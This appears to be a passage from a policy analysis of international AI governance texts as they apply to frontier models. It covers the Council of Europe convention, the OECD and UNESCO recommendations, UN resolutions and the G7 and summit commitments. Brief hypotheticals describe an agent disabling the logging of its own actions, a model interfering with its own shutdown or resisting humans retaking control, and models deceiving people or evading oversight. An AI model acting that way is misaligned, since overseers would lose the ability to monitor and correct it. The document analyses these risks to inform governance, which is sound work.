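The company in the example could describe its model's intended use no more specifically than as help with lawful tasks. Customers could choose to use it for tutoring a child, drafting a contract or controlling laboratory equipment. Making a weapon is not an intended use. The model's ability to help with that comes from training, as Schwab and colleagues argue of dangerous capabilities generally, so an assessor who looked only at the tutoring product would probably miss that ability.

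Under Article 16, a state must take "due account" of an AI system's intended use and separately consider the severity and probability of potential impacts, including impacts from misuse. The drafters add that the duration and reversibility of harm are very important. So a state could regulate dangerous capabilities within Article 16. But a state that preferred to regulate AI by sector could rely on the words "context and intended use", which the Explanatory Report treats as a source of flexibility for governments.

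### Constraints that a system cannot override

Paragraph 103 of the Explanatory Report might seem to fill part of this gap. It recommends that a system have built-in constraints it cannot override, that it respond to its human operator, and that the people who oversee it have the necessary training and authority.

But the paragraph explains Article 15(1), on procedural safeguards for people whose rights an AI system significantly affects. It applies where a system makes or substantially informs "decisions impacting on human rights", and then only "where appropriate". If an immigration office used the company's model to assess asylum claims, an official should be able to review the decisions, and the system should not be able to override its limits.

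During the eight months of internal use, an agent might turn off the software that records its actions on the company's servers. That would be a serious loss of control but not a decision about anyone's rights, so paragraph 103 would not cover it. Anyone arguing for controls in such a case would have to rely on the general risk provisions of Article 16, which don't mention constraints of this kind.

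### Mass-casualty risk and the right to life

None of the convention's articles mentions weapons or mass casualties. Article 4 is the most likely to cover them, because it requires measures to keep AI activities consistent with existing obligations to protect human rights. The drafters list the treaties that those obligations may come from, including the European Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, both of which protect the right to life. An attack that killed thousands would affect that right, so a state could not reasonably leave the risk out of its assessment under Article 16.

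What the state would have to do about the risk is less clear. On Stoyanova's account of human rights law, a breach depends on knowledge, causation and reasonableness, and each could cause difficulties here:

- Knowledge: published test results would help to prove that the state knew, or should have known, of the danger, but the convention doesn't require the company to share its results before release.
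- Causation: a measure such as a compulsory filter on questions about pathogens would have to have been capable of preventing or reducing the harm. The state could reply that the attacker would have found the same help elsewhere.
- Reasonableness: the state could argue that the measure would have obstructed medical research or other important interests.

A government that had taken some sensible precautions would therefore probably not be in breach, even after an attack. No court has settled this. When Stoyanova wrote in 2025, the European Court of Human Rights had not yet given a judgment on harm from the use of AI systems, and its closest cases concerned mass surveillance and facial recognition.

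Another, more basic difficulty is that human rights law concentrates on harm to identifiable people. The feasibility study that preceded the convention recognised that AI could also harm society more widely. The treaty addresses this mainly through Article 5, which protects democratic institutions and public debate, but the treaty has no equivalent provision for physical catastrophe.

Unlike the convention, the right to life has no exemption for research. Article 21 of the convention preserves parties' existing human rights obligations, and the drafters expected even exempt research to comply with human rights law. A state's duty to protect life could therefore apply to the company's training, testing and internal use when the convention did not. But that duty would come from the older human rights treaties, so it would exist without the convention.

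### Do "graduated and differentiated" measures have to be stricter for frontier models?

Under Article 1(2), a party's measures "shall be graduated and differentiated as may be necessary", depending on how severe and likely the harm is, and Article 16 repeats the idea. Some of the most important disagreements about the convention's effect on frontier models are about how much these words require.

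On one interpretation, the convention covers AI in general and creates no duty specific to general-purpose models. The Explanatory Report ties the grading to risk "within specific spheres, activities and contexts", such as policing or welfare, and leaves each party to balance the competing interests, including its "national agenda for artificial intelligence". A government could therefore grade its rules by sector without mentioning models.

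The opposing argument relies on the word "shall". If measures must match the severity and probability of harm, and frontier models could cause the most severe harm, then a state that applied the same measures to them as to spam filters would be in breach. The convention would therefore indirectly require tailored rules for frontier models, even though it doesn't name them.

This argument finds some support in Stoyanova's view that a treaty without risk categories is not necessarily weaker than the EU AI Act. Stoyanova links the missing categories to the abstract style of a framework treaty. The convention's general duties also avoid the Act's unresolved dispute over how to prove that an AI system itself, and not just the official decision it assists, poses a significant risk of harm.

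But duties can be strong without being tailored. Stoyanova also writes that the convention does not tailor its obligations to levels of risk, because it doesn't distinguish between them. The comparison with the AI Act covers only the Act's rules on high-risk systems, so it does not show that the convention is as demanding as the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models.

Suppose a state had strict rules for AI in policing and medicine but none for frontier developers. If it had never considered the weapons risk, the argument from "shall" would be persuasive, because Article 16 requires a process for identifying and mitigating risks. But the state could correct this without adopting a frontier law. It might cite its controls on dangerous pathogens and its criminal law on biological weapons, since the convention accepts existing measures that apply regardless of technology. Although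 other governments could criticise those measures as inadequate, no clause requires rules for the model's developer. The words "graduated and differentiated" therefore make it hard to justify ignoring a serious risk from frontier models, but they let the state choose its response.

### HUDERIA

A government or company that wants more detailed guidance can use HUDERIA, a method for assessing the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The committee that negotiated the convention developed HUDERIA from a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) combines a general procedure with lists of risk factors.

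HUDERIA has little legal force. It is voluntary, and the publication states that it is neither an aid to interpreting the convention nor a means of implementing it. *HUDERIA Model* (2026), a Council of Europe news announcement, reported that the Committee of Ministers had "approved" the lists in February 2026, but according to the organisation's record of the meeting, the ministers' deputies "took note of" them.

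Under the procedure, assessors first analyse the system's purpose, design and setting. They then consult the people it may affect, if this seems useful, and judge each possible harm by its seriousness, extent, reversibility and probability. Finally, they plan how to avoid or reduce the harm, and review the assessment as the system or its surroundings change. They can stop early if the first analysis shows little risk.

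The method is technology-neutral and has no separate category for general-purpose models, either in the general procedure or in the lists of risk factors for a system's application and design. The initial analysis covers the system's purpose and the contexts in which its makers intend it to be used. Most of the examples are systems with a definite function, such as a surgical robot, a recruitment tool or a system that predicts which borrowers will default. The design list includes large language models as an example of probabilistic models, whose outputs can be hard to explain or predict.

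Some of HUDERIA's questions would still be useful to the company in the example. Before anyone builds or deploys a system, HUDERIA recommends considering whether its benefits outweigh its risks, including the risk of misuse beyond its intended purpose. It also includes a question about what opportunities the system gives malicious actors. Where a system informs or makes decisions that may affect human rights, HUDERIA suggests built-in limits to stop it "autonomously exceeding its intended scope". This suggestion is close to paragraph 103 in wording and setting.

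The entry on repurposing is the most relevant. It covers "dual-use", "capability escalation" and the design choices that often make repurposing possible, such as transferable models and open interfaces. HUDERIA's example is a face recognition system first used to confirm people's identities and later used to find petty criminals at a concert. Under HUDERIA, assessors should update or repeat the assessment when this happens. This is practical for a system that changes function once or twice, but the company's customers would find new uses for its model every day. The company would therefore need to assess the model's capabilities directly, and HUDERIA's questions on design do not include a test for help with weapons.

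## What do the OECD, UNESCO and United Nations texts ask of powerful models?

The OECD's Recommendation and UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cover an AI system's whole life, including design and testing, whereas the Council of Europe convention has an exemption for research and development. Both recommendations address developers as well as governments. The company that tested its model for help with weapons and then used it internally for eight months would therefore be covered by both from the start of training. But neither is binding, which probably made such broad coverage easier for governments to accept.

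### The OECD's five principles

Governments that adhere to the OECD Recommendation make a political commitment to promote and implement its principles. The text also "calls on" all AI actors to do the same "according to their respective roles". In its report on the Recommendation's first five years, the OECD (2024) counted 46 adhering countries: its 38 members, including the United States, and eight others, such as Brazil, Egypt and Singapore. China is not among them, but it belongs to the G20, whose leaders in June 2019 welcomed AI principles drawn from the Recommendation. The G20 principles are not binding either, and they predate the OECD's later changes.

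The five principles now read, in outline:

- **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being:** "stakeholders", meaning everyone involved in AI or affected by it, should pursue outcomes that benefit people and the planet.
- **Rule of law, human rights and democratic values:** AI actors should respect these throughout a system's life and adopt safeguards such as human oversight.
- **Transparency and explainability:** AI actors should tell people when they are dealing with AI and give those it harms enough information to challenge its output.
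- **Robustness, security and safety:** systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable risk, even under foreseeable misuse. This principle does not name who is responsible.
- **Accountability:** AI actors should answer for how their systems work, keep records of data and decisions, and manage risk at every phase.

Five further recommendations cover government policy on research funding, digital infrastructure and data, regulation, the labour market and international cooperation. Under the one on regulation, governments should review their rules "as appropriate" to encourage innovation and competition, and consider controlled environments for testing AI. None of the five includes supervising the developers of powerful models or requiring tests from them.

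### What changed in 2024

Ministers revised the principles on 3 May 2024. OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, an article announcing the changes, links them to rapid advances in AI, "particularly in general-purpose and generative AI". The changes to the five principles were these:

| Principle | 2019 wording | 2024 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and well-being | Sustainable development and well-being | Adds "environmental sustainability" |
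| Rights and values: scope | Human rights, democratic values, privacy, fairness and labour rights | Adds "misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI", with respect for freedom of expression |
| Rights and values: safeguards | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight", including against misuse and uses outside the intended purpose |
| Transparency: general information | "a general understanding of AI systems" | Adds "including their capabilities and limitations" |
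| Transparency: explanations | Information that lets affected people understand the outcome | Plain information on data sources, factors, processes or logic, "where feasible and useful" |
| Safety: level of risk | No "unreasonable safety risk" | No "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" |
| Safety: control | No provision | Mechanisms to override, repair or decommission systems |
| Safety: information | No provision | Mechanisms to "bolster information integrity", where technically feasible |
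| Accountability: duties | Responsibility for proper functioning; record-keeping and risk management came under safety | Record-keeping and risk management move here; adds responsible business conduct and cooperation with suppliers and users |
| Accountability: risks | "privacy, digital security, safety and bias" | "harmful bias", human rights, labour rights and intellectual property |

In the recommendations to governments, the revision added support for open-source tools and more emphasis on making different countries' rules work together.

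Several of these changes respond to generative AI. The OECD report attributes the new wording on disinformation to increasingly convincing synthetic content, and the reference to intellectual property to concerns that had grown "dramatically" with generative models. It attributes the wording on misuse to the fact that people can use adaptable systems for tasks their designers never intended. For a frontier model, that wording is more useful than the convention's reference to "context and intended use", because it directs the developer's attention to what others might do with the model.

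The revision also loosened one provision. Under the 2019 text, AI actors were to provide information that let affected people understand an outcome. The revised text describes that information in more detail but calls for it only "where feasible and useful". This limit may be realistic, since developers often cannot explain why a large language model gave a particular answer. But AI actors may then be expected to provide the least information about the systems that are hardest to explain.

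The Recommendation mentions neither general-purpose AI nor generative AI, although the OECD's background notes to it refer to generative AI several times. The revised principles apply to AI systems of every kind, even though officials had a narrower category available. In December 2023 they sent adherents a questionnaire about the opportunities and risks of "advanced AI models", with questions drawn from the G7's Hiroshima work.

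The clause on control is the most closely connected with frontier models. It provides that mechanisms should exist for people to safely override, repair or decommission systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". The OECD report proposed the clause in light of discussions about humans losing control of AI, which it describes as a key topic at the 2023 Bletchley summit.

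The clause is much more general than the debate that led to it. It would apply to a warehouse robot that keeps hitting the shelves or a program that miscalculates pensions, where an off switch and a repair procedure would probably be enough. A frontier developer would have to consider whether a model could interfere with its own shutdown, but the clause doesn't mention this possibility or recommend testing for it. It names no responsible actor and is qualified by "as appropriate". It is also hard to apply to a model that anyone can download, because each operator could shut down its own copy but the developer could not withdraw copies run by others.

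Like the convention's "graduated and differentiated" measures, the Recommendation can be read as already expecting more of frontier developers. It says AI actors should manage risk according to "their roles, the context, and their ability to act", and several principles call for measures "consistent with the state of the art". But the text leaves each company to work out what its role requires, so two frontier developers could reach very different answers without either clearly departing from the principles.

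The revised Recommendation therefore fails the class test and the force test. Its control clause comes closest to passing the conduct test, but makers of ordinary systems should have control mechanisms too. The Recommendation neither excludes military AI nor contains any provision about it. The OECD lists no revision after May 2024.

### The OECD's 2026 guidance for companies

The *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which the OECD (2026) approved in January 2026, gives more specific advice. According to the OECD, all its members, 17 partner governments and the EU support it. The guidance is voluntary and is meant to help companies follow both the AI Principles and the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises, a set of government-backed standards for responsible business.

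Due diligence here means a continuing process in which a company adopts a policy, identifies harms it may cause or be connected to, prevents or reduces them, checks whether its measures work, reports on them, and helps provide a remedy where appropriate. The guidance covers suppliers of data, chips and capital, companies that build or operate AI systems, and companies that only use them.

General-purpose AI and foundation models come up in three passages, none of which creates a separate set of expectations for their developers:

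- **Setting priorities:** a general-purpose system may connect a company to harms caused by hundreds or thousands of business relationships. The company may start with the areas of greatest risk, so this passage makes the task more manageable and adds no duty.
- **Control points:** a control point is a place in the supply chain where a few companies deal with a great many others. The OECD gives foundation models and chip manufacturers as examples. A business can check whether these companies carry out due diligence instead of examining every company in the chain.
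- **Ending a relationship:** a company should normally consider leaving a harmful supplier as a last resort. The guidance accepts that this may be impossible with developers of general-purpose AI, because there are so few of them.

The passage on control points could have some practical effect. If banks and hospitals asked a frontier developer for evidence of its safety work before signing contracts, the developer would have a commercial reason to produce it. But the effect would depend heavily on these customers' bargaining power, and judging by the passage on ending relationships, they may have little.

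The guidance's practical examples are closer to a frontier safety policy. A developer that isn't confident it can train a safe model at the planned scale could train a smaller or weaker one first. It could protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with a copy could use to run the model), set up a programme to detect insider threats, and release the model in stages. The OECD also suggests considering risks before deployment, including theft of the model and misuse "from internal use". The guidance therefore clearly covers the eight months of internal use, which might fall outside the Council of Europe's convention.

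When severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, the guidance describes it as important to responsibly stop developing and deploying the system until the company can manage the risk. It also recommends a high bar for redeploying a model that has proved capable of causing harm. These are strong recommendations for a text of this kind, but they are examples, and the OECD explains that they are not a checklist and will not suit every situation.

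The guidance also lists potentially high-risk uses, compiled from other frameworks. The first entry covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including how AI could make weapons easier to develop. The list also includes exam scoring, credit decisions and border control. The OECD calls its approach "risk-agnostic" and expects each company to identify its own priorities.

OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* criticises this aspect of the text. The organisation, which campaigned for stronger guidance with trade unions and other civil society groups, was disappointed that the final version "fails to identify the myriad human and environmental risks from AI", but still considers the guidance useful. The criticism has some merit for frontier models, because the developer decides how much priority to give the weapons risk. The guidance limits that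 freedom somewhat. It asks companies to rank harms by their gravity, reach, reversibility and likelihood, and to monitor a severe but unlikely harm alongside milder, more likely ones. A developer that ignored a possible mass-casualty attack would struggle to show that it had followed this method.

Under the three tests, the guidance mentions powerful models but sets no separate rules for them. It describes conduct suited to them only as options, and it is not binding.

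### UNESCO's recommendation on ethics

UNESCO adopted its Recommendation in November 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. The Recommendation asks member states to apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis", through legislation or other measures, and to involve companies in carrying them out. It also gives ethical guidance directly to AI actors, a term that includes researchers, businesses and end users.

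UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence does not give a single definition of AI, because the definition would have to change with the technology. It describes AI systems broadly, as systems that process information in a way that "resembles intelligent behaviour". This description covers today's frontier models and a great deal of much simpler software.

The text starts from four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles put these into more concrete terms:

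- proportionality and doing no harm
- safety and security
- fairness and non-discrimination
- sustainability
- privacy and data protection
- human oversight and determination
- transparency and explainability
- responsibility and accountability
- public awareness and literacy
- adaptive governance that involves many groups

UNESCO's text then covers eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, governance, data, international development, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication, the economy, and health. The list reflects UNESCO's mandate, and none of the areas is devoted to the capabilities of models.

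UNESCO's stricter requirements usually depend on how someone uses AI. Under the proportionality principle, a person should make the final decision where the effects may be irreversible or a matter of life and death. The same principle rules out AI for social scoring (rating people's general conduct) and mass surveillance. Decisions with lasting or otherwise serious effects on users require a meaningful explanation. A government that used a small, cheap program to score its citizens would therefore be acting against the Recommendation, while a frontier model that taught algebra would not trigger these stricter requirements.

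Domestic rules follow a similar pattern. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found that prohibitions concerned what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. They point out that enforcing a prohibition on use has to wait for harm. Like the convention's reference to intended use, this approach suits social scoring, where the use itself is wrong, better than it suits a model that can help design a pathogen.

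On one reading, the proportionality principle could reach further, because it requires that no process in an AI system's life cycle, including research, "exceed what is necessary to achieve legitimate aims". A government could argue that training a model with dangerous biological skills is unnecessary for any legitimate product. But a developer of a general-purpose model could cite medical research, education and many other aims, and the Recommendation gives no way to judge how much capability those aims justify.

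The other principles give only limited help. UNESCO's short principle on safety calls on actors to avoid, prevent and eliminate unwanted harms and vulnerabilities to attack, and recommends better access to quality training data as a way to do so. Better data may make a medical classifier safer, but it would not by itself stop a capable model from assisting an attacker. Under the principle on oversight, the decision to cede control to AI "remains that of humans". This assumes that people choose when to hand over control, and does not address a system that resists their attempts to take it back.

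The ethical impact assessment is the main practical tool. Member states should introduce frameworks to identify a system's benefits and risks, and to monitor and reduce those risks, particularly for systems that public authorities use. Developers should test systems that may threaten human rights before putting them on the market. This resembles the pre-release testing in frontier laws, but it depends on the possible threat to human rights, regardless of the model's size or ability. A recruitment tool might need testing for discrimination, and a frontier model for that and several other dangers.

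UNESCO presents the impact assessment as a response to the problem that governments can't regulate every aspect of AI without stifling innovation. A companion tool, the Readiness Assessment, helps countries put the Recommendation into practice. A government could use the impact assessment to examine a frontier model thoroughly, but the Recommendation sets no capability threshold at which a government should do so.

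UNESCO's Recommendation does not expressly exclude military uses, but it applies only to ethical questions within UNESCO's mandate, and one of its aims is to encourage the peaceful use of AI. It also provides that "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems", which would count against fully autonomous weapons. The Recommendation fails all three tests because its stricter expectations depend on how a system is used and compliance is voluntary.

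### The General Assembly's 2024 resolutions

UNESCO and the UN General Assembly include many countries that had no part in the OECD's work. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) argues that frameworks such as the OECD principles are gaining influence without the involvement of most countries of the "Global Majority", its term for economically marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. For many of these countries, access to computing power, data and training is at least as pressing a concern as the risks of frontier models, and the UN texts reflect this.

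The General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI governance, resolution 78/265, by consensus in March 2024, on a proposal from the United States. The resolution, which covers only non-military AI, encourages states to develop domestic rules and to support ways of identifying, testing and reducing risks before AI systems are deployed. It also calls on states and others not to use systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. The request for testing before deployment could apply to frontier models, but the resolution addresses AI systems generally and sets no threshold to single out the most powerful ones.

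Resolution 78/311, which China proposed and the Assembly adopted in July 2024, mainly asks states to help developing countries with skills, infrastructure and access to AI, and to cooperate so that the gap between countries does not widen. A state could comply by training engineers or sharing computing facilities. The resolution sets no safety duties specifically for frontier developers.

Both General Assembly resolutions are non-binding recommendations to states. Neither singles out frontier models or encourages conduct specific to them. In December 2024 the Assembly also adopted a resolution that affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to gather states' views. It did not set limits for particular models either.

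### The Global Digital Compact and the two new UN bodies

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wider agreement on international cooperation. In its section on AI, governments make political commitments to promote scientific understanding, help developing countries build capacity, make national approaches more compatible, and promote transparency, accountability and human oversight. The Pact deals with military AI separately, and governments agree there only to continue assessing its risks and opportunities.

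In the Compact, states also promised an independent scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly set out how both would work in resolution 79/325 of August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. Its task is to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and to publish an annual summary that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can therefore describe a danger and the evidence about possible responses, but cannot tell governments which to adopt.

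The dialogue is a meeting of governments and other interested groups. The resolution scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Topics include safe and trustworthy AI, capacity, human rights, and the compatibility of national rules. The co-chairs summarise the discussion. The mandates of both bodies exclude military AI.

Neither mandate treats frontier models separately, although the panel's remit is broad enough for it to study them. Such a study could help governments that have no frontier developer and little technical expertise of their own. But the resolution gives the panel no right to test a model or demand information from its developer, and the dialogue cannot adopt binding rules. The Compact and the 2025 resolution therefore fail all three tests. Even if the panel found a model dangerous, the developer would have no new legal duty until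 a government or legislature imposed one.

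## Which international texts single out the most advanced models?

In late 2023, governments also began to agree on texts specifically about the most advanced AI. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued two on 30 October 2023: the Hiroshima Process Guiding Principles and a longer Code of Conduct. Summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi produced more, and in 2026 the United States and China opened talks. Some of these texts describe a class of powerful models, which the OECD and UNESCO recommendations do not. None of them is legally binding, though the promises companies made at Seoul are almost as detailed as a statute.

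### Who the Hiroshima Code is for

The G7 leaders welcomed both documents in a joint statement, available on govinfo, the US government's archive of official publications. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a guide from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, describes the Principles as eleven voluntary points and the Code as a companion set of eleven voluntary actions.

The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan) offers guidance to organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", a group that covers leading foundation models and generative AI. It calls all of these "advanced AI systems" and doesn't distinguish models from systems. It sets no compute threshold, lists no qualifying capabilities, and doesn't assign anyone to decide which systems qualify.

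Schwab and colleagues group the Hiroshima Process with the EU AI Act as examples of governing models by their capabilities rather than applications by their uses. That fairly describes whom the Code addresses, but the EU also gives companies a numerical threshold. Without one, the Code has no figure to go out of date, but the maker of the world's tenth-best model has to decide for itself whether that model is among "the most advanced". This would be a serious defect in a law with fines, but it does little harm in a voluntary code, because a company that endorses the Code has in effect already decided that the Code applies to it.

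The G7 presented the Code as a stopgap for organisations to follow while governments worked on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. It accepted that countries might implement the actions in different ways. According to the *Documents of Achievement* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the G7's later policy framework pairs the Code with Guiding Principles "for All AI Actors". The Principles therefore now have a much wider audience, while the Code is still for developers of advanced systems.

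### The eleven actions

Most of the Code's actions would be sensible for AI of any kind.

| Action | Main content | Specific to powerful models? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manage risks throughout development | Internal and independent external testing at several points, especially before release | Partly: testing suits any AI, but some of the listed risks arise mainly with very capable models |
| 2. Deal with problems after release | Monitoring for weaknesses, incidents and misuse; rewards for people who report flaws | No |
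| 3. Report capabilities and limits | A public report on each significant new release, with test results | Partly: most useful for models with many possible uses |
| 4. Share information and report incidents | Exchange of evaluation reports and findings about dangerous capabilities | Partly |
| 5. Adopt and disclose risk policies | Governance, privacy policies, staff training | No |
| 6. Invest in security | Protection of model weights, servers and data; detection of insider threats | Mostly: theft matters more when a model is dangerous |
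| 7. Identify AI-generated content | Watermarks and similar methods, where technically feasible | No: suits all generative AI |
| 8. Prioritise safety research | Research and tools to reduce safety, security and social risks | No |
| 9. Address major global problems | Climate, health and education | No |
| 10. Support technical standards | Help with developing international standards, and use of them | No |
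| 11. Protect data and intellectual property | Data quality, privacy and copyright safeguards | No |

The first action lists risks that testers should consider. One is that a system might make it easier for people, including those outside governments, to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Others are offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, bias, threats to privacy, disinformation, and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. Much of this list makes sense only for very capable models, since a simpler system such as a spam filter cannot copy itself or design a weapon.

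The wording is weaker than the list of risks suggests. Organisations "commit to devote attention" to these risks "as appropriate", which a developer could arguably do without running a demanding test for any of them. The fourth action, on incidents, uses the phrase "work towards". It sets no deadline for reports, does not define an incident, and lets the developer decide what to share with public authorities.

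Suppose the company from the earlier example, whose model helps novices culture a pathogen, had endorsed the Code. The company should reduce the risk, document its response and describe the evaluation in a public report. But the Code calls for these reports only on "new significant releases", so the company could use the model internally for eight months before it published anything. It should protect the weights during that time, and should also consider what might happen if the model helped train its successor, a use that might fall outside the Council of Europe convention.

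The Code's introduction also comes close to a prohibition when it states that organisations "should not develop or deploy" advanced systems in ways that help terrorists, encourage crime or create "substantial risks" to people's safety or rights. The Code gives no measure of "substantial", so two developers with the same test results could reach opposite decisions about release.

### Bletchley's definition of the frontier

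*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) followed within days. The participants were the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China. New Zealand joined in October 2024. No later summit text on frontier risk has had the support of both the American and Chinese governments.

The declaration says that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also includes "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm, so a program that only designs proteins might qualify.

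The word "today" makes the definition ambiguous. It could mean November 2023, in which case many models that anyone can now download are frontier models, because they are more capable than anything available then. It could also mean the day someone reads the declaration, in which case the threshold rises as models improve. The second reading fits the declaration's purpose better, and the choice has no legal effect.

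The governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse or loss of control, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They affirmed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing and evaluations, and encouraged them to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities. The governments themselves resolved to cooperate, build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies, which could differ by country, but they did not promise to require any tests.

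On the summit's second day, a smaller group that did not include China discussed testing in more detail. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, reports that ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together.

### What governments agreed at Seoul

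The next summit, in May 2024, produced separate texts for leaders and ministers. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces them. The leaders of the same ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, which gives safety, innovation and inclusivity equal standing. Only one sentence deals with frontier AI, a term the declaration doesn't define. That sentence recognises developers' "particular responsibility" and notes the commitments that companies had just made.

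In an annex, the leaders stated their intention to work together on the science of AI safety. They wrote that this work "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring incidents and creating evaluations together, so each government could choose what to do.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a much more specific statement the following day. Brazil, China and Ireland, all present at Bletchley, were not among them. The ministers described two kinds of dangerous capability:

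- **Help with weapons:** a model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons.
- **Escape from oversight:** a model could get round safeguards, manipulate or deceive people, or copy and adapt itself without human approval.

The ministers recognised their role in working out, with companies and researchers, the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without proper safeguards. They had not yet set any thresholds, but planned to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the end of the summit, called this the first agreement among countries to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI.

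The ministers also recognised their role "to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models that are "commercially or publicly available". That wouldn't include a model that a company used only internally. The sentence on outside evaluations is broader, covering frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions" that could pose severe risks, whether or not anyone outside the company can use them. A government that wanted to examine the example company's model during the eight months could cite that sentence, but it would need a separate legal basis for the examination.

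### What companies promised at Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the summit's first day. The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, lists sixteen organisations:

- **North America:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- **Europe:** Mistral AI
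- **Asia:** G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China

More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's official page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer, accepted the commitments, although China's government signed neither of the summit's main texts.

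Each organisation promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would handle severe risks, before the summit in France. The framework had to cover a sequence of steps:

1. **Assess the risks** of a frontier model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. **Set thresholds** at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, explain how it chose them, and give examples.
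3. **Explain the safeguards** that will keep risks below the thresholds, such as changes to the model's behaviour or better security for unreleased weights.
4. **Decide in advance what to do** if a model reaches a threshold, and continue only if the remaining risk would stay below it.

If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the organisations "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

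These thresholds apply to the risk that remains after safeguards, so a dangerous capability alone does not breach them. Suppose the company in the example decided that its model must not more than double a novice's chance of producing a dangerous pathogen. In tests without safeguards, the model triples that chance. The company trains it to refuse such questions, adds a filter, tightens security around the weights and tests again. The model now raises the chance by only a fifth, so the company may release it. A month later, an outside researcher finds a way around the filter, and the model triples the chance again. If the company can't repair the filter or find another safeguard, it has promised to stop.

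The promise covers development as well as deployment, so it would apply during the eight months of internal use. Neither the Hiroshima Code's public reports nor the ministers' reference to publicly available models covers that period as clearly.

The companies have considerable control over what the promise means. Each sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" that include its home government "as appropriate", and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough. Two developers with the same model could both keep the promise even if one stopped when the risk doubled and the other continued until it had increased tenfold. The text also allows companies to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the change and their reasons. A company under pressure from a competitor could therefore raise a threshold shortly before its model reached it.

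There was a reasonable case for this flexibility in 2024, when nobody had an accepted way to measure how much a model adds to the danger of a biological attack and ministers had only just agreed to look for common thresholds. A single number set at Seoul might have been arbitrary. The commitments also limit how vague a threshold can be, because it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached it. A framework that promised only to avoid "unreasonable harm" would fail that requirement. But an outsider can check a company's conclusion only with enough information, and companies may withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They should still share those details with trusted actors, including the government of the country where they are headquartered. The commitments give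 other governments no such assurance, even if millions of their citizens use the model.

The companies defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This drops the word "today's" and narrow AI from the Bletchley definition. Removing "today's" fixes the problem with the date, but the definition can now exclude models that are still dangerous. Suppose two companies have models that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and a third releases a far better model. Read strictly, the definition no longer covers the first two models, because they don't match the best, even though they are as dangerous as before. A compute threshold has the opposite fault, because it still covers a model long after that model has become ordinary.

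The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier models, so they commit a signatory without one to very little. Mistral and Cohere may be in that position, since their models fell below California's compute threshold on the July 2026 estimates, although the Seoul definition depends on capability rather than compute.

### Paris and New Delhi

The text agreed in Paris in February 2025 did not include the ministers' proposals on thresholds. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which deals mainly with access to AI, jobs, the environment and competition. The statement commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there, but it does not define frontier AI and contains no further requests of its developers. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The British government said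 the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

The declaration from the AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI through computing resources, skills and economic development. Cooperation under it is voluntary, and the United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed it. Companies also made voluntary commitments at the summit under the "frontier" label, but these covered data on how people use AI and better testing in different languages, and set no limits on dangerous capabilities.

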